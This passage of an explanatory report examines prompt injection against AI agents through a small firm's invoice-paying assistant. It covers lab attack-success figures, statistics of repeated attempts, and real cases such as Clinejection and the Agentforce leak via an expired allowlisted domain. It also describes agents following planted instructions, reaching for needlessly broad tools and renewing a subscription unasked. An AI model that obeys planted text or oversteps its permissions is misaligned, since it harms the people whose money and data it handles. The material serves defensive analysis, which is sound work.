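| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards differ between rows. The coding and computer-use tests used probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a second check, on the model's outgoing actions. Attackers had to get past both, and none did. Anthropic says that the product in question, Claude Cowork, never runs without the probes, so no customer uses the set-up behind the browser figures for the model alone.

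Anthropic says these tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the same scenarios used in the test and try many times. A thief emailing Ruth's firm would not know how she had set up the assistant, and each failed email would give somebody another chance to notice. The browser tests also favour the attacker because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, whereas in ordinary use the assistant might never open the page.

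Newer and more capable models are not reliably safer. In the browser, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and about 30 times as often against Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic described the updated Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark, but that benchmark does not cover the same browser scenarios.

OpenAI's main internal test of indirect injection uses GPT-Red, a model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means that the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The cheaper models in the family improved much less. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, 鲍 gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying ChatGPT customers, and 95.80% for GPT-6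 Luna, the free one. By this measure, an attack is about 14 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as likely against Luna. A supplier that moved Ruth's assistant to a cheaper model to save money could undo most of the improvement without any change that she could see.

In a different test, GPT-6 Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. In samples where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 11%, while Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday browsing.

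OpenAI's tests of Dots come closest to Ruth's situation. The attacks were emails from realistic senders that tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. GPT-Red wrote them after being given the agent's task, tools and confirmation policy (the rules for when it must ask the user). In one version of the test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests and told or asked the user about them. In the other version, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time and revised it after seeing how the agent responded. The agent kept no memory of earlier attempts, so repeated attempts could not make it suspicious. GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, and none succeeded.

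Human testers impersonated colleagues and posed as online services, and their early tests exposed problems with how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says that known vulnerabilities remain, but that exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several surfaces. The testers did not succeed with hidden instructions or malicious attachments.

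GPT-Red's failures therefore show only that Dots resist GPT-Red, the kind of attacker Astra trained against, and people who tried different approaches had more success.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, p is 0.2% and n is 15, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. Anthropic's figure was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, which would still give 2.2%. The formula also overestimates in every other case, sometimes by a wide margin.

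| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 alone, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5 alone, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5 alone, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

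The last row shows why. An average success rate of 0.54% across fourteen scenarios, with 200 attempts each, is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All 15 were in one scenario. The attacker's success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen, so the average doesn't describe any of them.

Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together because they share the task, the tools and the model's particular weaknesses. A second attempt rarely succeeds on a scenario where the model is secure. On a weak scenario, it succeeds about as often as the first, but it adds nothing to the count of broken scenarios if the first has already worked. The true pattern is surely more complicated, but the Gray Swan result for Opus 5 would be the same if, for example, 6% of attempts succeeded on one scenario in thirty and none succeeded on the rest. The average success rate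 would be 0.2% per attempt. Fifteen attempts would break the weak scenario with a probability of about 60%, which works out to an average of 2.0% of all scenarios.

For Ruth, the average rate matters less than whether paying invoices from email is one of the weak scenarios. If it is, the published average greatly understates her risk, and a thief who keeps trying will probably succeed. A benchmark with 28 scenarios is unlikely to include her set-up, so she can find out only by having someone test it.

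The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. That is true when the attacker works through a fixed list of instructions, but an attacker who sees the agent's replies can make the twentieth attempt much better than the first.

Clustering also matters to a company with many customers, because a given planted text usually works on either a good share of identical assistants or almost none. The company is therefore more likely to see no thefts for months and then a great many in an afternoon. Suppose someone sends the same planted email to a million identical assistants, and the published success rate is 0.2%. The expected number of thefts would be 2,000 if that rate held for this email, but the actual number will usually be far higher or close to zero.

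### How much a clean result proves

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%. Any lower rate would have had more than a 5% chance of producing the same result. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same value for p.

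The limit depends on what counts as a trial. The browser test included 1,290 attempts, ten in each scenario, and counting every attempt would lower the limit to about 0.23%. For the reasons above, ten attempts on one scenario give much less information than ten separate scenarios, so the higher figure, which counts each scenario once, is safer. The tests of Dots have the same problem on a larger scale. The limit for the bulk test is 0.018% if it is treated as 16,600 independent attacks and 3.0% if it is treated as 100 runs. For the 2,638 adaptive attempts, the limit is 0.11% if each attempt counts as a trial and 3.0% if each of the 100 chains does.

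Small tests leave even more uncertainty when some attacks succeed. If one scenario out of 14 is broken, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%, at the same level of confidence. With four out of 40, it could be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Some apparent effects of safeguards are smaller than this random variation. When Opus 5 used a computer without first writing out its reasoning, the attack success rate was 0.39% without the probes and 0.43% with them, which Anthropic points out was a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts.

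All of these limits also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, and nobody has such a sample. Anthropic picked scenarios with strong attacks that the model was sure to see, which should make its browser test harder than ordinary use. But the test contains only attacks that somebody had thought of by July 2026. The 2.3% limit on the success rate therefore applies only to similar attacks in similar scenarios, and can't be assumed to hold for next year's attacks.

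Proving a very low rate by testing alone quickly becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scenario in a thousand can be broken, a tester needs to try about 3,000 different scenarios without breaking any. Showing that fewer than one in a million can be broken would take about three million.

### Injections on the public web and in real attacks

To answer her question, Ruth needs to know both the attack success rate and how many planted instructions will reach her assistant. There is little evidence on the second.

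People do plant instructions for AI systems. *Positive review only* (Nikkei Asia, 2025) reported that 17 research papers on a public website contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favourably. The academics who wrote the papers wanted good reviews, and they needed no technical skill to plant the instructions. A supplier that wanted its invoices paid early could do much the same.

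More serious harm has also occurred. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that an instruction in the title of a bug report could mislead an AI assistant used by the makers of Cline, a programming tool, and give an attacker a route to the keys for publishing new versions. About a week later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program on users' computers.

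None of this gives a success rate. Most of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected were demonstrations, and victims could easily miss a theft like EchoLeak. The companies that run the agents could count the planted instructions their agents read, including the ones that fail. Regular figures like these would be more useful to Ruth than another benchmark.

Her estimate depends heavily on the share of messages that contain a planted instruction, which she doesn't know. Suppose her assistant reads 300 messages a week, or 15,600 a year, and one in ten thousand contains an attack. It would meet between one and two attacks a year, and if each had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.3%. If one message in a hundred contained an attack, it would meet 156 a year, and the formula for independent attempts would give about 27%. Both shares are invented,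 and they differ by a factor of 100, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models on the Gray Swan benchmark.

This calculation doesn't apply to a thief who has chosen Ruth's firm specifically. He will keep sending instructions until one works or somebody notices, so the estimate should use results for many attempts by an attacker who adapts. Firms that regularly make large payments to new accounts should probably assume that someone is targeting them this way.

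### Whether training can make models resistant

The laboratories base their case on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. Much of the fall at OpenAI is credited to adversarial training, in which one model writes attacks, another learns to resist them, and both improve. OpenAI turned to an automated attacker, GPT-Red, because human testers could not keep pace with new models. Its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, which it then used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI extended the method for Astra while trying to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks, because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but be useless.

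The gains are large, and some of them were measured with outside attackers. On the Gray Swan attacks, Astra's attack success rate is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Anthropic's own tests, success per attempt fell by a factor of 8 to 13 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, depending on the surface. The longer trend in computer use is steeper still. The 78.6% reported for Opus 4.6 in February would match 11 of 14 scenarios, and in July attackers broke Opus 5 in one of 14. If the scenarios and attackers were roughly the same in both months, this is a remarkable change in under six months.

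David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Schneier and Raghavan do not deny that success rates can fall, but they doubt that a model can be made fully secure while instructions and untrusted text share one channel. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2025, the same month as David C's post, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about its web browser. The company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

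OpenAI published that before its results with GPT-5.6 and Astra, but the results do not contradict it, since a fall from 27.0% to 8.5% does not show that the problem will ever go away. The two camps partly use different standards. David C is thinking of the kind of guarantee that a well-written program can offer against SQL injection, while the laboratories are trying to make attacks rare and expensive, as a bank does with card fraud.

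The sources do disagree about what the low success rates mean for an attacker with time and money. A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's habits. OpenAI checked for this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in training, and Astra still did well. That is encouraging, but jailbreaks come from users, unlike planted instructions, and the human testers of Dots still found openings that GPT-Red had missed. Guo and colleagues saw their attacking model's success rate rise slowly when the defending model was held fixed, as any released model is until its next update.

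Training may also have a downside that attack success rates do not measure. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its stronger models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An assistant that made the same mistake in real use might dismiss a genuine message from the bank as an attack.

On present evidence, training has made injection much less likely to succeed, and there is no sign yet that the improvement has stopped. But no published result justifies treating a model as immune, and the doubters are right not to trust one the way people trust a database. If the attacks tested resemble those Ruth will face, an 8.5% chance of a successful injection within fifteen attempts is far from safe for an agent with access to the firm's bank account.

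A long public contest would do the most to persuade people who doubt that a model can resist planted instructions. Skilled attackers would have to fail against a fixed model with its safeguards off, in several thousand varied scenarios, for prizes large enough to compete with the proceeds of theft. The next model would then have to repeat the result against attackers who had studied the first. Only a design that keeps instructions and data separate inside the model could satisfy someone who wants a guarantee.

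The laboratories would have less reason for optimism if an attacker trained from scratch against a new model succeeded as often as attackers did against its predecessor, or if the same few texts kept working on successive generations of models. The same would be true if success rates stopped falling while spending on adversarial training kept rising. A large theft through a model with a near-perfect score would probably change more minds than any of these results, although a single theft is little evidence about a rate.

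## Cutting permissions to what the task needs

Ruth has to plan for a planted instruction succeeding, and the damage it can do depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. Computer scientists formalised it in the 1970s, thinking mostly of programs that did one predictable job. An assistant's job changes with every request, so the permissions it needs change too. It doesn't need access to the bank to rearrange meetings, or permission to delete mail to pay an invoice.

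### Why a request in the prompt is not a limit

The simplest way to restrict an assistant is to write the restriction into its instructions, but this works only if the model follows them. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how much this limitation matters, using agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and controlled a web browser in which the user was already signed in. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a note planted there led the agent to approve an outside program's access to the user's account. In the other, the note supplied a web address where a service would then send the account's billing events. Without a defence, the agents followed the planted note in all 73 runs. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, they never took those actions.

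Hossen then instructed Haiku to treat page text as untrusted and to accept only the user's task as authority for a grant of access. The unauthorised approval still went through in 7 of 10 runs. On pages that labelled the parties more clearly, the same instruction cut this to 1 in 10, so a firm that tested only those pages would have badly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service held a list of what the task authorised, such as one named program's access to one named account, and it rejected everything else. In all 70 attack runs, the agents followed the note as before and sent the request, but the service refused it. The service also allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had asked for it. The method requires somebody to turn an ordinary request into such a list, and a service that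 checks against it.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured models' decisions separately from their effects. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model had read the planted text and requested an action, Hagverdiyev submitted the same request several times, once with a credential that allowed anything and then with credentials limited to the actions and records the task needed. With the broad credential, 8.9% to 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited credentials, none did, although the models were equally misled in both cases.

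Hagverdiyev wrote the limits by hand, and the main experiment did not check whether the agents finished their work correctly. A smaller test did, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks. With broad permissions, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs, and the agents completed the user's task in 5. With limited permissions, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed the task in 6 runs. Even without attacks, they completed it in only 9 of 24 runs, so the test is weak evidence of how much limits would hinder a capable assistant.

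### Whether agents hold back by themselves

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have the judgement to use only the permissions they need when they have more, with no attacker involved. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. For a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that read the calendar and one that opened the whole workspace, including email. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail at times with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a case against the agent if, within five turns, it used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

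Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did it more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. If a bank connection drops at a busy time, Ruth's assistant could therefore become more likely to use any more powerful tool she has left available to it.

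Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of needlessly broad tools. After such training, one small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced the use of broad ones, though less so once tools began to fail. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to avoid needlessly broad tools cut its rate to 27%, which is still far too high for an agent that handles money.

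The risk grows when an attacker tries to hijack the agent. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built GrantBox, a test environment with 122 tools from ten real tool servers, covering cloud computing, email, files and personal data. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and 50 hijacking attacks. Each of four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3) faced 500 combinations of a request and an attack. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agents chose each action as they went, and 79.05% when they wrote a plan first.

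These rates are far above those in the developers' recent system cards, but GrantBox tested older models, used attacks that gave plausible reasons for the harmful action, and added no defences. It shows how often attacks can succeed when an agent has many powerful tools and the only protection is the model's own resistance to attack. It does not compare broad permissions with narrow ones.

### Tools, actions and records

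Somebody therefore has to set limits outside the model. Ruth usually learns that a limit is too tight when a job fails, but she has to look for limits that are too loose because they cause no errors.

She can start by limiting the tools the assistant sees. Tool servers tend to offer far more tools than a task requires. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts over 90 on GitHub's official server. Iyer and Babu built a system that selects which tools to show the model at each step. It reveals a risky tool only if the tool is on a path to the user's goal and a trusted step has already established permission, for example by confirming the recipient.

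They tested it on a simulated office with 100 tools, using 80 tasks that could prompt a model to use a risky tool too early. With each of seven hosted models, a version that showed tools according to need but ignored risk let 25% of planted instructions trigger a risky call. The full system let none do so. Under both versions, all seven models completed every task that needed an authorised risky action.

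The fall to zero is close to guaranteed, since a model can't call a tool the harness won't run. The result for completed work is more informative, and it depended on a setting. The system scores each possible route to the goal as

number of steps + λ × total risk points

where a high-risk tool has 4 points and λ is the weight the operator gives to risk. With λ at 0.5, a one-step route through a high-risk tool scores 3 and beats a safe route of four steps. The system would choose such a shortcut, find that nobody had authorised it, and stop. In a run with a simple scripted agent, half of the tasks that required authorisation failed for this reason. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9, and none of them failed.

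An agent can still misuse the tools left visible after others are hidden. The payment tool has to be visible during an invoice run, for example, and Iyer and Babu state that their system does not catch bad arguments, such as a changed account number. The protection also fails if the text of an email can record that a recipient has been confirmed.

The next decision is whether the assistant may write as well as read. If it can read the mailbox and prepare drafts but not send or delete, a planted instruction cannot make it forward a contract or delete a year of correspondence through the mail tool. Ruth then has to send each message herself. The assistant will soon report an error if it lacks a write permission it needs, but an unnecessary one may go unnoticed for years.

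Limiting the records an agent can read is often the easiest way to protect against a leak. The assistant that pays invoices could have access to one folder of incoming invoices instead of the whole mailbox, so it could not read salary letters, whatever it was told. But it would also miss any invoice filed in the wrong place, and Ruth would find out when the supplier sent a reminder. To check whether the assistant's access is still too broad, she can ask it to look up something it should not be able to see.

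### Recipients, sites and spending

A list of permitted recipients limits where an assistant can send information. If the assistant can write only to existing clients and suppliers, a misled assistant cannot send the firm's files to an unknown address, though it could still send one client's papers to another. The firm has to add each new client to the list. A list of permitted sites limits web access in the same way, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows one as a setting in Codex. A missing entry in either list becomes apparent when a message or page is refused, but an outdated entry causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

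Software can easily check spending limits, provided the payment request arrives as separate fields rather than as a sentence. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives the example of a purchasing agent that can't pay invoices above $50,000 or vendors outside the approved register, and needs a person's approval for payments above $10,000. The software would reject a proposed payment of $1.2 million however the agent came to propose it.

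A spending cap can still allow payments the user did not intend. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a $500 limit does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use a person's account on another service without the password. A bank using it can typically ask whether the agent may make transfers, but the permission does not record that the user wanted to send Bob $100.

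The proposed replacement, PAuth, gives the user's request to each service involved, and the service uses a language model to work out in advance which calls the request implies. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 card balance, the bank accepts a $100 payment to the card company and refuses one of $101. Signatures on the figures prove which service supplied them, so the agent cannot invent a balance. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

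PAuth assumes that the user's request is unambiguous and that the service's model translates it correctly. Ruth's request to pay this week's invoices would be a hard case for PAuth, because the amounts come from documents that outsiders wrote.

Some payments are also within every numerical limit but not part of the agent's job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription to document-signing software and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be acceptable, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A payment tool that requires an approved invoice number would block the renewal, but it would also send small urgent purchases back to Ruth.

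### Credentials, sandboxes and withdrawal

A credential, such as a password or a token, proves to a service that the assistant may use it. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A token that works only for invoice payments and expires after an hour is of little use to someone who steals it the next day. OpenAI advises issuing short-lived credentials for a particular task and keeping them out of the context window, where a misled model could repeat them. If the token expires too early, the invoice run stops halfway with a login error, and Ruth must find out which payments went through before restarting it. She will probably not notice that a token lasts too long until somebody misuses it.

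A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. It is essential for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because nobody can list in advance everything such a program might do. An assistant in a sandbox that contains only this week's invoices cannot copy the client files from Ruth's computer. But a sandbox doesn't control what the agent does through connections that were deliberately left open, so an assistant with access to the bank tool could still send a payment to a thief.

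OpenAI also warns that a harness does not by itself provide isolation, so Ruth should ask her supplier what separates the assistant from the rest of her computer. The usual drawback of a sandbox is that a job can fail because a file or program it needs is missing. To check for gaps, someone can try to open a file and a website that should both be blocked from inside the sandbox.

Withdrawing access takes more than closing the assistant. Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, as OpenAI's guide explains: a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent has stopped, and work already under way may continue after someone has cancelled the token. Permissions that the agent itself granted, like those in Hossen's test, remain too. Ruth needs to do five things, and it is worth practising them before she has to do them in a hurry:

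1. Stop the current job and any scheduled ones.
2. Revoke the assistant's access at the bank, the mail service and every other connected service.
3. End open sessions and cancel tokens that have not yet expired.
4. Remove access that the assistant gave to other programs, people or web addresses.
5. Try a harmless action with the old access, and check the services' logs for anything later than the withdrawal.

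Limiting the assistant's permissions is much easier if it has its own logins. If it shares Ruth's, revoking its access also locks her out, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them did what.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Few small firms will set every one of these limits for every task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a shorter test. It names three properties:

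- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a job needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

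The rule is partly based on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft. "Change state" includes payments and deletions, and "sensitive systems" includes a bank account that holds no secrets. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant (AB) reads the web and knows the user's details, so a person confirms its bookings. A research assistant (AC) browses freely in a sandbox without the user's logins or private data. A programming agent (BC) can change a company's internal systems, but a filter blocks text written by outsiders from reaching it.

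Ruth's assistant has all three properties. It needs A to read invoices and B to pay them, so only C can be removed. Meta accepts restricting recipients as a way to do this. In its example, an email agent may write only to trusted addresses, or to others once a person has checked the draft. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can pay only known suppliers would pass the test. It would still move the firm's money, so passing depends on how safe those suppliers are.

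Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, false statements or excessive permissions, and that it does not prevent some less serious effects of injection, such as a misleading answer. An agent with B and C can still delete the wrong folder by mistake, even if it reads no untrusted input. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

Applying the limit per session is another weak point. Meta treats a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start, but text planted in an earlier session can return through the agent's memory. An agent that reads the web on Monday and pays invoices on Tuesday has two of the three properties each day, but if both sessions share a memory, it effectively has all three. An agent can also switch to a different pair of properties partway through a job, which Meta considers safe when the switch breaks every path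 from untrusted text through private data to an outside effect. The harness would have to enforce that order, but Meta doesn't explain in detail how.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a similar trade-off through a setting called Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on 4 June. At launch, OpenAI recommended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people did not need it.

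The mode mainly restricts how data can leave. ChatGPT can read saved copies of web pages but makes no live requests to them, so an attacker cannot receive data hidden in a request for a page. The mode limits image display for the same reason. It also blocks downloads and turns off Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks in a browser. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, personal users also lose shopping agents and the connection to their finances. With these restrictions, an assistant like Ruth's could do very little.

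The same page also lists the mode's limits. Planted instructions can still arrive in an uploaded file or a saved page and distort an answer. The mode does not change memory or affect Codex's network access. In a company's workspace, connected apps stay available unless the administrator removes them, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every data leak. A user with a personal account can also turn the protection off for a single chat, which helps when a task needs the web but also lets someone in a hurry bypass the protection.

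Willison (2026) approved of the design because it relies on fixed restrictions, which an attacker cannot override by persuasion, rather than on another model to detect attacks. But Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not offer robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, argued that the mode is worth the loss of function for people at higher risk. A small firm may well belong in that group only on the days it handles a client's confidential papers.

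### How limits stop working

Permissions tend to grow. For example, if a payment cap stops an assistant from paying an urgent invoice, someone might raise the cap and never lower it. O'Reilly describes how weeks without an incident make each further connection feel safer, although they are poor evidence that no attack will come. Very tight limits can also lead to broader permissions, because people who can't get their work done switch to a less restricted tool.

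Permissions can also grow without a decision by the user. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that almost all the programs that connect agents to tool servers accept new tools automatically. If a supplier's update adds a tool that deletes things, the agent gains it at once. Blocking unknown tools until someone has reviewed them prevents this. *Progent* (2025) is a system that enforces rules on the names and arguments of tool calls. These rules can change during a task, so Progent uses a mathematical solver to determine whether a proposed change narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and it prevents them from widening silently.

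Tools that pass inspection individually can be dangerous in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 tool servers offering 90,200 tools. The scan repeatedly found risky chains of tools. In some cases, one tool checked its inputs but another on the same server offered a way around the check. The scan reports possible weaknesses in code and does not measure how often anyone exploits them.

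The combination may also span several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes judging an agent by what it can influence as well as by what it can do itself. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the resources involved are sensitive and far enough apart in the organisation. Suppose Ruth's firm has one assistant that reads email and updates a spreadsheet of suppliers but can't access the bank, and another that makes payments from that spreadsheet but doesn't read email. A stranger's message could still cause the first assistant to change an account number that the second uses for payments. An arrow shows that such a route may exist, not that anyone has used it. The paper illustrates the method with an invented company.

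A limit can fail even if nobody changes it. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a way to steal customer records through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma sells security for AI agents, so the company had an interest in the publicity, but Salesforce did fix the flaw. An outsider could submit hidden instructions through an ordinary enquiry form on a company's website. The instructions stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent then put customer data into a request for an image, much as in EchoLeak.

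Salesforce limited such requests to a list of web domains. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. The list worked as designed and allowed the data through, because it recorded domain names but not who owned them.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce deployed its main fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain again and began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list. Like the earlier list, this one needs somebody to check that each entry still belongs to the organisation it names. Ruth should check supplier accounts in the same way and remove suppliers the firm no longer uses.

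### The largest loss from the office assistant's payments

Suppose the firm has £180,000 in its account and an agreed overdraft of £20,000, and pays about £8,000 a week to 40 regular suppliers. With Ruth's full access, the assistant could send £200,000 to a stranger in a single payment, unless the bank sets a lower limit.

Now suppose the bank accepts the assistant's payments only to those 40 accounts, up to £5,000 each and £12,000 in any seven days. The bank is a better place for these rules than the harness, because they still apply if somebody gets hold of the assistant's login. The assistant must not be able to change the list or the caps. Ruth compares the bank's records with the firm's orders once a week.

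| | Full account access | Known payees with caps |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive money | Anyone | 40 suppliers |
| Largest single payment | £200,000 | £5,000 |
| Largest loss between weekly checks | £200,000, plus any money that comes in | £12,000 |
| Largest loss between monthly checks | £200,000, plus any money that comes in | £60,000 |

The monthly figure is five times the weekly one because the assistant could reach the seven-day cap on the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th. Checking every week therefore protects the firm as much as cutting the cap to a fifth would, and it delays no genuine invoices. A separate cap for each payee would also help, since a window cleaner who charges £90 does not need a limit of £5,000.

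Restricting the assistant's permissions also makes the losses less serious. If an email tells the assistant to pay a stranger's account, the bank refuses the payment. Any misdirected money goes to a real supplier, who will usually return it. In exchange, Ruth has to add each new supplier herself and make the annual insurance payment, which exceeds the assistant's cap.

Several frauds remain possible. A dishonest supplier can inflate an invoice or send it twice while staying below the caps. A thief who controls a supplier's bank account can collect whatever the firm pays into it. A thief can also forge an invoice in a real supplier's name so that the firm overpays the supplier, then try to persuade the supplier to "refund" the excess to another account.

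The list itself is now the most valuable target. A thief who convinces Ruth that a supplier has changed banks gets the next genuine payment, up to £5,000, without having to mislead the assistant. She should confirm any change of account by calling a number the firm already had, never one in the message that announces the change.

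## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

Permission limits cap the harm a misled assistant can cause, but a stranger's email can still influence which of the permitted actions it takes next. Several groups assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they have tried to remove that influence through the design of the software around it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the common principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that an agent free to attempt any task can meet this standard with current language models, so all their designs restrict what the agent can do.

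### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

In the simplest design, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the harness runs only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can still change the text of the email, but it cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the assistant chose the calls and the recipient before it opened the calendar.

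That gap matters more when the planned tools are broad. An assistant asked to tidy a computer's files might plan to use only its search and move tools. Text planted in one of the files could lead it to search for confidential documents and move them to a public drive, without making any call outside the plan. A plan for Ruth's invoices has a similar weakness if it includes a payment but leaves the account number blank.

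### Two models, one of them without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's orders and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

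Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of her latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name VAR1. The privileged model sees only the name and asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2, and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model then asks the controller to display VAR2. A planted command can spoil the summary, but the model that reads the command cannot pay or delete anything. Willison allows an answer to go straight to the privileged model only if it is a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check.

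A separate model for untrusted text gives attackers a second target, as Schneier and Raghavan objected in October 2025, but an attacker who fools a model without tools can only make it produce wrong text. Six months earlier, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) had said that a later design based on Willison's seemed like "an important advance".

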